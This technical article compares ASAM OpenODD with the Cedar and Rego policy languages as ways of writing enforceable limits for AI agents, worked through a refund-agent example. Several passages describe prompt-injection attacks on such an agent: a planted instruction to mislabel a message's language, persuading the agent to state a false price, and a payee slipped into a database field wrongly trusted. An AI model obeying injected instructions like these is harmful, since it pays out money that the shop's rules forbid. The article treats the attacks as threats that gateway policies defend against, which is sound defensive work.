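# Writing machine-readable operating limits for AI agents: ASAM OpenODD compared with Cedar and Open Policy Agent

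## What operating domains and permission policies describe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or paying out a refund. Whoever deploys an agent has to set limits on it, and software can check those limits only if they are written in a form it can read. Two families of languages already exist for this. Engineers of automated vehicles developed operating domain languages, chiefly ASAM OpenODD, to list the conditions a vehicle is designed for. Programmers developed policy languages for access control, the part of a computer system that determines who may do what. Two of these are Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Rego, the language used by the program Open Policy Agent.

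An agent envelope is a document stating the conditions and limits within which an AI agent may act. Its author needs elements of both operating domains and permission policies. An operating domain document states the conditions a system's makers designed it for. This is a factual claim, so it can be false, as a bridge's load rating can be. A permission policy records a decision by someone in charge that a particular caller may now perform a particular action on a particular object. That decision can be unwise or unfair, but it isn't a factual claim that could be false.

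### The design domain and the real one

The central term in driving standards is the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, a German standards association, gives two examples in its concept paper for the OpenODD language. A low-speed shuttle may have an ODD of urban areas with fixed routes, including pedestrians and cyclists. A motorway chauffeur's ODD may cover only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

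An ODD belongs to a system. According to ASAM, people often confuse it with the world the system drives through, which has a separate term, the operational domain (OD). ASAM's concept paper uses OD for the world as it actually is. ISO 34503, the international standard on ODDs (ISO, 2023), uses it more loosely for any set of operating conditions, including synthetic test conditions. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the system at this moment. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in which people expect to use the system.

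A toy example from Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, makes the relations easy to see. Let a road be a motorway, a regional road or a rural road, and let the time be day or night. The operational domain is then the set of all pairs:

OD = {motorway, regional, rural} × {day, night}

That gives six pairs. A car on a regional road by day has one of them, (regional, day), as its COD. Suppose engineers built the car only for motorways, at any hour (Shakeri's example does not include this design decision). Its ODD is then {(motorway, day), (motorway, night)}. That set does not contain (regional, day), so the car is outside its ODD, however well it is driving.

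ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the TOD or the ODD is larger. One paragraph describes the TOD as often the larger set, with the ODD inside it, a later one describes the ODD as generally the larger, and a third allows either. In the toy example, a town might want the car on motorways and regional roads by day only, and then neither set contains the other. Where people will use a system in conditions beyond its ODD, the standard still requires its makers to add safety measures for those conditions, such as a fallback manoeuvre that starts when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

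*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) traces some of this confusion to the SAE definition, which leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined and does not relate the ODD to the OD. Shakeri instead defines the ODD as the subset of the OD in which engineers designed the system to operate safely. Shakeri also separates the ODD from its specification. The ODD may be an infinite set, since it can contain every speed between zero and some maximum, but the specification is a finite list of statements. Each statement limits one attribute, which is a named property that a condition can test.

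As an illustration Shakeri takes a vehicle that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, up to 60 km/h, and turns the sentence into three statements:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place. The translation removes ambiguity, as intended, but it also changes the meaning twice in three lines. "Up to 60" allows exactly 60, but the formula excludes it. A road where pedestrians are prohibited can still have a pedestrian on it, so the English sentence covers a situation that the formula excludes. Shakeri was simplifying on purpose, and neither change weakens the paper's argument. An author who turns a company's refund rules into formal conditions will face the same two risks, getting a boundary value wrong and mistaking a rule for a fact.

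An ODD describes operating conditions but not behaviour, apart from a few properties of the vehicle itself, such as its speed. If someone adds the behaviour of the cars and pedestrians, ASAM calls the result a scenario. ISO 34503 does not cover the monitoring of ODD attributes. Even a complete and correct ODD does not enforce its own limits, so someone has to build the part that measures the COD, compares it with the ODD and reacts.

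### Tool calls, requests and gateways

Permission policies stop a forbidden action before it happens. A language model produces text and cannot pay out a refund by itself. The developer gives it definitions of tools, and to use one, the model returns a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function with named arguments. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* explains that either the developer's own code or the cloud service then runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. The request can be checked against a policy before the tool runs.

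A Cedar request has four parts. The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what the action affects, and the context holds the other circumstances. Cedar returns a deterministic allow or deny, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). For a refund, the principal could be the customer for whom the agent acts, the action the refund tool, and the resource the order, with the amount in the context. Open Policy Agent instead accepts any structured data as input, according to its *Introduction*, so each policy author decides how to structure a request.

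A policy engine evaluates each request against the policies and returns a decision, which takes effect at a gateway that tool calls pass through. Open Policy Agent is designed around this separation. It makes decisions and leaves enforcement to the software that requests them. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, customers store policies in an engine and attach it to a gateway, which intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* places both outside the agent's code, so the policy applies however the developer built the agent.

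That placement matters because outsiders can mislead agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, considers a rule, enforced outside the agent, under which a refund may not exceed the original purchase price and each order gets one refund at most. Whatever an attacker persuades the model to request, total refunds cannot exceed the sum of the purchase prices:

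total refunds ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where pᵢ is the price of order i. Nobody has to understand the model to know this. The guarantee reaches only as far as the gateway does, though. AWS describes enforcement as covering the tool traffic that passes through the gateway, and a tool that the agent can reach by another road is outside it. The bound is also a bound on money. It would hold just as well for an agent that refunded the wrong customers all day.

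### A permitted refund outside the design conditions

Suppose a shop builds a refund agent, tests it on English and German messages about orders paid in euros, and adopts Brooker's rule for permissions. A customer writes in Portuguese about an €80 order, and the agent requests an €80 refund. The engine allows it because the amount does not exceed the price and the order has had no earlier refund. But the agent is outside its ODD, since nobody has tested whether it can tell a complaint about a late parcel from a request for money back when the message is in Portuguese.

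The next customer writes in English, also about an €80 order, and wants the postage back as well, so the agent requests a refund of €95. The developers designed and tested the agent for this kind of situation, but the engine refuses the request because €95 is more than €80.

The two cases call for different reactions. In the second, a refusal is enough, and the agent can try again with a smaller sum. In the first, a refusal would be unfair to a customer who may well be owed the money. The shop wants the agent to stop and a person to take over the conversation, much like the fallback manoeuvre of a vehicle that has left its ODD.

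A single policy could cover both. The shop could put the language of the message into the context and forbid refunds unless it is English or German. Cedar allows this, and it may be the sensible choice for a small deployment. However, the tool call already carries the amount but not the language of the message, so the shop needs another component to detect and report the language, which is monitoring that ISO 34503 does not cover. The engine also returns "deny" in both cases, so unless the policy author labels the rules carefully, someone reading the log cannot tell whether the agent lacked authority or competence.

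The two kinds of limit also change for different reasons. Shakeri points out that a vehicle's ODD changes whenever its sensors or design change. By the same reasoning, a shop that replaces its agent's language model may widen or shrink the agent's ODD without changing anyone's authority. A manager can raise the refund ceiling by signing off on it, but adding Portuguese to the ODD requires testing. One file can hold both kinds of limit, but its author should keep them separate.

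### How the two families arose

The driving family grew out of standards work in Britain. In 2020 BSI, the national standards body, published PAS 1883, a taxonomy that lists, in a hierarchy, the attributes an ODD may mention. A PAS is a specification written quickly to meet an immediate industry need, and BSI's *PAS 1883* already allowed for its content to feed into an international standard. ASAM followed with the concept for OpenODD, which eMove360 (2022) reported on 8 February of that year. A group at the University of Warwick led the work. One aim, according to University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*, was to let manufacturers and authorities find out whether a vehicle is allowed to drive in an authority's area. This aim involves using a design document to answer a permission question, so the two families were never fully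 separate.

ISO 34503, published in August 2023, applies mainly to vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves within limits. At level 5 the ODD is unlimited, so there is nothing to specify. ASAM describes ISO 34503 as structured natural language for human readers, and OpenODD as also readable but meant mainly for computers. Version 1.0.0 of OpenODD came out on 3 April 2025. ASAM (2025) specifies a data model that can be written in YAML (a plain-text data format), in tables, or in ASAM's language for driving scenarios. It covers the OD, COD and TOD as well as the ODD. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) records that BSI turned its old specification into a guide to the ISO standard that year and removed what ISO had superseded. Every application area that ASAM lists for OpenODD belongs to driving, so using it to write an agent envelope means adapting it to a different field.

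The policy languages come from general computing. Programmers use Open Policy Agent to enforce rules across cloud services, software build systems and API gateways. FreeBSD's package description lists it as a graduated project, the highest maturity level, of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after open-source infrastructure software. Cedar is a language only for authorization, which AWS released as open source on 10 May 2023. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), Cedar's developers prove properties of a formal model of its engine and test that the working program matches the model. AWS gave Cedar to the CNCF in late 2025, at the foundation's entry level.

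Cedar's use for agents is recent. AWS previewed policies for AgentCore on 2 December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and made them generally available on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). Cedar evaluates one request at a time, but many rules that companies want for agents concern sequences, such as an approval before a payment. In August 2026 AWS therefore released Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions on what the agent did earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported that AWS meant the first open-source interpreter only for exploring and testing, although AgentCore already supported the language. AWS has since introduced a local engine for Dogwood.

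Most of this record comes from AWS, which wrote Cedar and sells the service built on it, so NVIDIA's choice of Cedar is better evidence that the language suits agents. On 9 November 2026, Raman (2026) explained in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA's agent sandbox was adopting Cedar because a program can always determine how two Cedar policies compare, the language is an open standard, and it offers a path to rules about sequences. In *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Pogorelec (2026) described AWS's newest step, a preview service in which a language model drafts policies from a company's documents. Automated reasoning then checks the policies for conflicts with each other, and the service deploys the approved ones to the gateway.

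### Five demands on a language for agent limits

At the concept stage, ASAM wanted OpenODD to be searchable, exchangeable, extensible, readable by both machines and people, and "measurable and verifiable". Five requirements matter most for an agent envelope, and the refund agent example shows why each one does.

The language needs typed attributes, so that the author can declare that the amount is a number and that a message's language comes from a fixed list. A tool can then catch a misspelling such as "Germna" before the rule goes live. The language also needs units, because 80 may mean euros or cents. ASAM's concept paper defaults to SI units where an author gives none, which works for metres and seconds but not for money. Finally, the language needs logical operators so that the author can join and negate the shop's conditions, which are "English or German", "paid in euros" and "not already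 refunded".

Verifiability means that someone must be able to tell, while the agent is running, whether a condition holds. It also means that a program should be able to check the document beforehand for rules that contradict each other or can never apply. ASAM's concept paper includes a test engineer who wants to know whether an ODD contains such rules, and AgentCore checks for them in policies that it drafts from plain English.

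The last requirement is toolchain support, meaning working programs that edit, translate and enforce what the author has written. The two families currently differ widely in this support. OpenODD 1.0.0 specifies how to convert a document from YAML to a spreadsheet and back, while a Cedar policy attached to an AgentCore gateway can already block the €95 refund.

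## Choosing the attributes the document may mention

A policy engine can refuse the €95 refund only if it receives the amount under the name the policy uses. The author's first task is therefore to decide which attributes the rules may mention and what to call them. Automated driving uses taxonomies that the whole industry can share. In Cedar, each application normally has its own schema, which declares the entities, actions and attributes that its policies may mention. Rego does not require a schema.

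### How OpenODD separates vocabulary from limits

ASAM specifies OpenODD 1.0.0 as a technology-independent data model in UML, a notation for diagramming types of things and how they relate. The model defines the parts of a taxonomy and how they connect, while separate rules cover the file formats. Taxonomies hold the concepts, and modules hold the rules that include or exclude conditions, so an author can tighten a limit without changing the concepts.

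OpenODD DSL is a third-party editor that follows the standard. Its *Define a Taxonomy* describes how the user builds a taxonomy from records, each of which groups several attributes and can contain further records, forming a hierarchy. The user also defines categories (fixed lists of values), quantities and units. To write the ODD itself, the user creates a module, imports a taxonomy and selects attributes from it. This is one developer's reading of the standard, so other tools may arrange things differently.

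The obvious taxonomy to import for a car is the one in ISO 34503. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists its three top-level categories as scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Roads and junctions are scenery, rain and fog are environmental conditions, and other road users are dynamic elements. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses a subset of the taxonomy to describe driving scenes and adds its own concepts. Autonomous ships have a separate taxonomy, and *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for agriculture.

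None of these has a place for a refund. The shop from the previous section would have to write its own taxonomy, perhaps starting like this:

```
refund case
    conversation
        language: English, German, other
    order
        currency: euro, other
        price
        already refunded: yes, no
    request
        amount
```

A new vocabulary may not need a new language. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates ODDs from YAML into logical formulas. Its operators, such as "include all of these", are fixed, but the taxonomy is left open so users can adapt it to other domains. That is encouraging for the shop, though the published example is a parking assistant and the other test material came from a vehicle manufacturer.

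### What only the concept paper explains

ASAM's concept paper, which predates version 1.0.0, explains in more detail how a taxonomy should work. Its proposals show the reasoning behind the standard but are not part of it.

In the concept paper, ASAM criticises existing taxonomies for being inconsistent about how an entry relates to the one above it. It proposes that each entry should always be a type of its parent, as a sports car is a type of car and a car is a type of vehicle. A rule about a parent then applies to everything below it, so an author who excludes junctions also excludes every type of junction. ASAM also proposes two separate trees. One holds attributes in a narrow sense, such as rain, which an ODD either includes or doesn't. The other holds the parameters that quantify them, such as the rainfall rate.

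The refund taxonomy above breaks the "is a type of" rule, because a language is not a type of conversation. Records like those in OpenODD DSL suit it better, since a record only groups attributes that belong together. The shop can still use a true hierarchy where it helps. For example, if "damaged in transit" and "wrong item sent" are both types of "seller's fault", one rule about "seller's fault" can cover both, as well as any type the shop adds under it later.

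ASAM expected authors to add attributes, and it wanted each addition to be traceable in the ODD that uses it. Traceability matters because two companies could easily define the same attribute differently by mistake. The paper's own example contains what is surely such a mistake. It adds an attribute called `too_cold` to the British taxonomy PAS 1883, for temperatures below 20 °C, and writes the definition in two candidate syntaxes. The limit is 20 °C in the first but −20 °C in the second, so at 0 °C `too_cold` is true under the first definition and false under the second.

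### Complete relative to a taxonomy

No taxonomy can list everything that might matter. The concept paper takes this point from PAS 1883 and concludes that an ODD can be complete only relative to its taxonomy. In symbols, let the taxonomy have attributes with value sets V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ. An ODD is complete relative to it if it assigns either "inside" or "outside" to every combination in

V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

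The language and currency attributes in the refund taxonomy give 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The rule "English or German, and paid in euros" is complete because it classifies all six, putting two inside the ODD and four outside. Completeness takes very little effort in the concept paper's scheme, since an ODD needs only a reference to its taxonomy and a default for whatever the author leaves unmentioned.

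Suppose a customer writes "see attached" in English and sends a photo of a broken vase. The taxonomy has no attribute for attachments, so the ODD counts this message as inside, like any other English message about an order in euros, even though nobody tested the agent on photos. The value "other" covers an unexpected language but not a missing attribute. A program can confirm that a document is complete relative to its taxonomy, but people have to find the attributes missing from the taxonomy by testing the agent and reading the conversations that went wrong.

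### The ISO taxonomy as reusable templates

ISO 34503 is written for people, so someone has to turn its taxonomy into a form that software can check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this in Pkl, a general configuration language. Apple developed Pkl for writing settings that a program checks before it produces the final file.

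They first drew up eight criteria. Three are about convenience and correctness:

- abstraction, so that an author can concentrate on one aspect of the ODD
- templates that reduce duplication
- automatic validation

Three more criteria come from ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. They require protection against unintended changes, readability for human reviewers, and proper management of safety requirements, including tracing each one back to its source. The last two criteria are that the language should accept changing taxonomies and that the ODD should help to run tests.

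Skoglund and colleagues' main template imports three others, one for each top-level category of the ISO taxonomy. An author creates an ODD by filling in the template, and can change its existing properties but not add new ones. In the part about lanes, the speed limit must be between 0 and 30. When they entered 31, Pkl stopped with an error that showed the violated constraint and its line in the template.

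The templates also usefully separate the attributes an author can omit from those the author must set. Lane width has a default value, so an author can ignore it, but direction of travel has none, so nobody can produce an ODD without choosing between left and right. An agent envelope could do the same. For example, a template for refund agents could leave the currency without a default, so that each shop using it has to choose one instead of automatically getting euros.

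Skoglund and colleagues judged that their templates fully met five of their own eight criteria and partly met the other three: readability, requirements management and support for testing. Pkl has no built-in version management, and the templates don't refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so a person has to make sure that each name in the code still matches the standard's definition. The researchers did not assess any other language against these criteria, and they call the work an initial proof of concept that may contain errors. It shows that a general configuration language can hold a large taxonomy and reject bad values, but not that Pkl does this better than OpenODD, which they still described as forthcoming.

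### A Cedar schema for each application

A Cedar schema lists the types of entity that exist, the attributes each type has, and the actions that principals can take. For every action it also gives the permitted types of principal and resource and the contents of the context. A schema for the refund agent might be:

```
entity Customer;
entity Order {
  price: Long,
  currency: String,
  refunded: Bool
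};
action refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Customer],
  resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long, language: String }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers. Before the policies go live, Cedar's validator checks them against the schema. It reports an error if a policy uses an attribute the schema doesn't define, such as the misspelled `context.langauge` or a customer's price.

Cedar can also evaluate policies without a schema, but then a misspelled attribute name can disable a policy. When a policy refers to an attribute that the request lacks, its evaluation fails and Cedar leaves it out of the decision. If the policy was a permission, someone soon notices that the agent has lost it, but a prohibition stops working silently.

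The shop doesn't have to write the whole schema by hand. Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each tool comes with a name, a description and a typed list of arguments. This list of tools, the tool manifest, already contains much of what a schema needs. Suppose the manifest describes a tool `issue_refund` with an order number, an amount in cents and an optional reason. A generator turns the tool into an action and its arguments into attributes of the context:

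```
action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: {
    input: {
      order_id: String,
      amount_cents: Long,
      reason?: String
    }
  }
};
```

AgentCore generates schemas in this way from the tools behind a gateway. The Cedar project also publishes a schema generator for MCP tools. It starts from a short outline in which the author names the principal and resource types.

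The generated schema describes the tool call accurately, but it represents the order only as a piece of text, `order_id`, whereas the handwritten version has an order entity with a price. The price and the language of the customer's message are both missing because the refund tool doesn't take them as arguments. An author can use this schema to cap every refund at €100, but not to write Brooker's rule that a refund may not exceed the purchase price. The generator therefore saves typing for attributes that the tool already takes as arguments, but the author still has to identify the others and arrange for their values to reach the engine.

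### Rego without a fixed vocabulary

Because Open Policy Agent accepts any input in JSON, a common text format for structured data, one team may put the refund amount in `input.amount` and another in `input.request.args.refund.value`. Neither has to declare this anywhere. That freedom suits an organisation that wants one engine for many kinds of software, but it leaves misspellings undetected. Take a rule that denies payments in other currencies:

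```
deny if input.curency != "EUR"
```

The input contains no field called `curency`, so the comparison has no value and the rule never denies anything. If the shop's policy allows any request that no rule denies, it will allow a refund in dollars.

Open Policy Agent's documentation describes an optional remedy. The policy author describes the input in JSON Schema, a format for describing the structure of JSON documents, and passes the schema to the type checker, which reports the unknown field. This checks the policy but doesn't by itself make the engine reject a request that lacks the currency. A team that has its tool manifest already has most of this schema, because MCP also describes tool arguments in JSON Schema, so there is little reason to skip the step for an agent envelope.

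### A shared vocabulary or one for each deployment

With a shared vocabulary, a program can check whether a vehicle's limits cover the conditions in a given place. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, a city and a carmaker describe their conditions with the same taxonomy. The city expects traffic density up to high, but the vehicle can handle only low and medium. The city's conditions also include cyclists, fog and snow, which are all outside the vehicle's ODD. Because of these gaps, which a program can find by comparing the attributes one at a time, the vehicle may not drive itself in the city.

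A company choosing between two refund agents would like to make the same comparison, but it can't do so directly if the suppliers use separate schemas. If one schema has `amount_cents` and the other has `refund_value`, someone has to work out whether they mean the same thing. Cedar can compare policies, which Raman gave as a reason for NVIDIA's choice, but only if both policies fit one schema.

However, a shared vocabulary takes years of committee work. Even in driving, that work is unfinished, and ASAM's OpenXOntology, which is meant to give its simulation standards a common set of terms, still has only concept status. A shared vocabulary can also include terms that a particular system does not measure, such as "light rain" for a car without a rain sensor. A schema generated from a tool manifest avoids this second problem because its required attributes are arguments that every valid call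 must contain.

A shared vocabulary would not make the rules portable either. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against policies before the call takes effect. It translates every call into records with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether the task permits the tool, and the policies refer only to these records. The developers tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of agent tasks that include prompt injections. On the AgentDyn tasks that contained no attack, an agent completed 77% with no defence, 60% with policies developed on AgentDyn's own training cases, and 10% with policies developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo policies, but they also blocked most of the legitimate work. Both sets of policies used the same form of records, so the difference must lie in the rules and in how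 well they fitted the new tools.

For now, an author does best to start with the deployment's schema, because the gateway can enforce it today. A small shared taxonomy could sit above it, with a written mapping that defines, for example, `amount_cents` in this shop as the refund amount in cents, including tax. Skoglund and colleagues faced the same delicate translation with the ISO standard, but a refund agent has perhaps a dozen attributes to map, far fewer than a road has.

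### Who supplies each value

A schema names an attribute but doesn't supply its value. If the shop fixed its generated schema by adding a `purchase_price` argument to the refund tool, Brooker's rule would pass validation but provide no protection, because the agent itself would supply the price. An attacker who could persuade the agent to request a €500 refund could also persuade it to state that the order had cost €500.

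Zhang and colleagues build the question of origin into their schema. They classify each record by what it is about (there are seven scopes, including the action, its parameters and the history) and by how the system obtains its value. There are three ways:

- Ordinary code computes the value from structured data. Whether a required approval is still outstanding is a record of this kind.
- A language model extracts the value from free text, choosing from a fixed list.
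- Logic combines other records, as in "the price is known and the order has had no earlier refund".

For the refund agent, the purchase price belongs to the first group and the language of the message to the second. The fixed list limits the errors possible in the second group. A customer who writes "treat this message as English" in the middle of a Portuguese complaint might get the model to choose "English", but can't get it to return an approval, because approval isn't on the list. Any combined record that uses a wrong choice will also be wrong.

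This matters because ActGov also uses a language model to record where an argument came from, in `arg_provenance`. This record is among the most important for security, and the model fills it in by reading text that an attacker may have written. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with ActGov for each of the four models tested, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. But these results are for the system as a whole, so they don't show how often the extracting model chose wrongly.

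A different approach is to have a person decide in advance which sources to trust. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which the policy author marks the user's instruction and selected fields of the company's own software as trusted, and retrieved documents and free text from tools as untrusted. The policy author also lists the arguments to protect under `bound_params`. In the paper's banking example, this is the recipient of a payment. While the agent works, AgentCap tracks the values that each source has provided. It rejects a payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted text, and accepts it if the user had named the same recipient.

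No model classifies the argument's origin here, so a cleverly worded message can't change the label. The agent does supply one value, the purpose it declares for a call, so Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat that purpose as evidence of good behaviour. AgentCap only checks that it is on the list for that tool. In their tests with GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks, but they ran each test only once.

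The weak point is the labelling. The AgentCap paper acknowledges that no part of the system can make up for a source wrongly marked as trusted. For example, a shop might mark the "delivery notes" field as trusted because it is in the shop's own database, forgetting that customers fill it in at checkout. An attacker could then enter a bank account number there, and AgentCap would accept it as a recipient.

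ActGov's threat model also assumes that the user's instruction is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user wants the task done properly. A refund agent's user is a customer asking for money. The shop can believe the customer about which order the complaint concerns, and perhaps about the broken vase, but not about what the vase cost. It therefore has to decide on trust for each attribute and not only for each source:

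| Attribute | Where the value should come from | Who could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund amount | The agent's tool call | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Purchase price, earlier refunds | The order database | Someone who can write to the database |
| Customer's identity | The login | Someone with a stolen password |
| Language of the message | A program that reads the message | The customer, by mixing languages |

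The agent can safely supply the amount, even though it is the easiest value to manipulate. The engine checks the same number that the tool then pays out, so an attacker who changes it still can't get more than the limit allows. The price justifies the payment, so the agent must not be able to choose it.

Neither a Cedar schema nor a JSON Schema for Rego has a dedicated field for the information in the last two columns, so the author has to put it in comments or a separate document. ASAM's concept paper offers a partial solution in one example, which defines a snowfall percentage with a type, a unit, a range and a `SOURCE` entry naming the database query that supplies the figure.

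## Giving attributes types and units

The refund agent's schema declares the amount as a `Long`, a whole number. Suppose the shop wants no single refund above €200, and the policy author writes this condition:

```
context.amount <= 200
```

Cedar's validator accepts the condition, but it limits refunds to €200 only if the payment tool also counts in euros. If the tool counts in cents, the limit is €2. A numerical limit on money, time or distance needs both a type, which determines what values an attribute can hold and what operations apply to them, and a unit, which determines what amount a value of 1 represents.

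### The same limit in euros and in cents

The author and the tool can use different units. The author may write 200, meaning euros, while the tool reports cents, or write 20,000, meaning cents, while the tool reports euros.

| Limit as written | Author's unit | Tool's unit | Largest payment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | euro | euro | €200 |
| 200 | euro | cent | €2 |
| 20,000 | cent | cent | €200 |
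| 20,000 | cent | euro | €20,000 |

In general:

largest payment = intended limit × (value of the tool's unit ÷ value of the author's unit)

The fraction is 1/100 in one mismatch and 100 in the other. The shop will discover the €2 limit on the first day, because an €80 refund reaches the engine as 8,000 and the engine refuses it. The €20,000 limit can go unnoticed for years. An €80 refund reaches the engine as 80 and passes, as does every other legitimate refund. Only a request above €200 would reveal the mistake, and those are the requests the shop wanted to stop. (For a minimum, such as a balance the agent must leave in an account, the harmless and the dangerous direction swap.)

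Testing with ordinary refunds therefore isn't enough. The author should send two requests through the real tool in its test mode, one for €200 and one for €201. The engine should allow €200 and refuse €201. With the €2 limit it would refuse both, and with the €20,000 limit it would allow both.

Brooker's rule that a refund may not exceed the purchase price avoids part of the problem. It is equivalent to amount ÷ price ≤ 1, and this ratio has no unit as long as both sums are in the same unit. If the order database stores cents and the tool reports euros, an €80 order has a price of 8,000, and the agent can refund up to €8,000 on it.

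### Rain and the rainfall rate

In ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, rain is a Boolean attribute, while the rainfall rate is a parameter of type float, a number that can have a fractional part, with millimetres per hour as its unit. The paper then divides the rate into classes, which it takes from an industry lexicon:

- light rain, below 2.5 mm/h
- moderate rain, from 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h
- heavy rain, above 7.6 mm/h

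An author can then exclude heavy rain by name, and a program with a rain gauge can determine that 8 mm/h is heavy. The name needs a numeric definition because its meaning can vary. An example elsewhere in the same paper defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with droplets under 1 mm, so a drizzle of 4 mm/h is light under that definition but moderate under the first. A shop that requires a manager's approval for "large refunds" needs to specify an amount for the same reason.

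ASAM's requirements for the language make the unit compulsory for everything except unitless ratios. One of the two candidate syntaxes has a statement for this:

```
MEASURE rainfall TYPE float UNITS mm/hr
```

The statement can also set a range and a default value. However, the paper's default to SI units conflicts with its own requirement, because it lets an author leave the unit out. One of the paper's examples limits the vehicle to 60 km/h in heavy rain in one syntax, but has only `speed < 60` in the other. The SI unit of speed is the metre per second, so under the default the second version lets the vehicle drive through heavy rain at almost 216 km/h.

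The sample list of parameters is also inconsistent about units. It gives degrees or radians for the sun's elevation and no unit for the density of road users. The paper spells millimetres per hour in three ways (`mm/h`, `mm/hr` and `mm_per_h`), which a program comparing unit names as text would treat as three units. This is a concept paper, and a standards committee can fix these problems. But the paper doesn't meet its own requirement, so an agent envelope needs a program that rejects a missing unit.

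### Physical types in OpenSCENARIO

ASAM already had a language with such a check, OpenSCENARIO DSL, which describes driving scenarios for simulation. The other candidate syntax for OpenODD builds on it. According to ASAM's *Types*, the language has Booleans, integers, floats, strings and lists of fixed values, as well as physical types for quantities such as length or speed.

The author defines a unit by giving the exponents of the seven SI base units and the radian, together with a factor and an offset. Speed, for instance, has exponent 1 for the metre and −1 for the second. All units of one physical type have the same exponents, so a program can convert between them through the base unit:

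base value = value × factor + offset

For kilometres per hour, the factor is about 0.2778 and the offset is 0, so 90 km/h becomes 25 m/s. For Fahrenheit, the factor is 0.5556 and the offset is 255.37, so 68 °F becomes 293.15 K (20 °C).

The exponents also let a program check calculations before the scenario runs. Multiplying 15 feet per second by 3 seconds cancels the seconds and leaves a length, which can be added to 10 metres to give 23.7 metres. Adding 3 seconds to 10 metres is an error. Every literal of a physical type must include its unit, so `speed < 60` is invalid. ASAM's *Domain model introduction* (2026), from the draft of version 2.2.0, still includes types with units.

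The check compares only the exponents of each dimension, so it can't catch a wrong conversion factor. ASAM's own examples appear to contain such an error. They define the foot per second with the factor 0.3048, but give no factor for the foot per second squared. The metre also has no factor, because its factor is 1. By the same convention, an acceleration of 1 ft/s² would count as 1 m/s², more than three times its true size. A unit system leaves fewer places to make a conversion error, but someone still has to define each unit correctly once.

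A shop can't use these types for refund amounts, because the only dimensions are the SI ones and the radian, which don't include money. The conversion formula would work for cents, with a fixed factor of 0.01 to the euro, but not for dollars, because their exchange rate changes every day.

### What OpenODD 1.0.0 kept

ASAM set up the project behind version 1.0.0 to turn the concept paper into a standard. ASAM's official summary of the standard covers taxonomies, modules and file formats but doesn't mention units. The best evidence that the standard kept units comes from the editor OpenODD DSL. Cognisarc's *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* lists quantities and units among the editor's main features. The user gives an attribute a primitive type, such as float, and a unit type. According to Cognisarc's *Define an ODD Module*, the user can enter a number with a unit when writing a condition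 and choose the unit from a list.

This suggests that version 1.0.0 still links an attribute to its unit but lets whoever writes the taxonomy choose the quantities. If so, a shop could define money as a quantity. It's unclear from the editor whether the standard requires units. An ODD written in the OpenSCENARIO DSL format, which version 1.0.0 also supports, can use that language's physical types and their mandatory units.

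In YAML, a unit is only text until a program interprets it. The YAML input that Rafie and colleagues give for VeriODD, their translator from ODDs to logical formulas, requires a parking lot longer than `12 m`. The output declares the length as an integer and compares it with 12. The metre has disappeared. In the example this does no damage, since the length of the current lot arrives as a plain 13 and everyone means metres. But if another component measured in feet, a lot of 13 feet, just under 4 metres, would pass. (VeriODD does not yet fully match the YAML format of OpenODD 1.0.0, so the slip belongs to the tool and not to the standard.)

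The integer type causes a separate problem. A lot 12.5 metres long satisfies the written limit, but an integer can't hold 12.5, so some component has to round it. If it rounds down to 12, the car won't operate in a lot it was designed for. Rounding down errs on the safe side here because the limit is a minimum, but with a maximum of €80 it would allow a refund of €80.99.

Ranges catch some mistakes, but they also need units. The Pkl templates by Skoglund and colleagues cap the speed limit at 30 but declare it as a float with no unit, so the cap could mean 30 km/h or 30 m/s (108 km/h).

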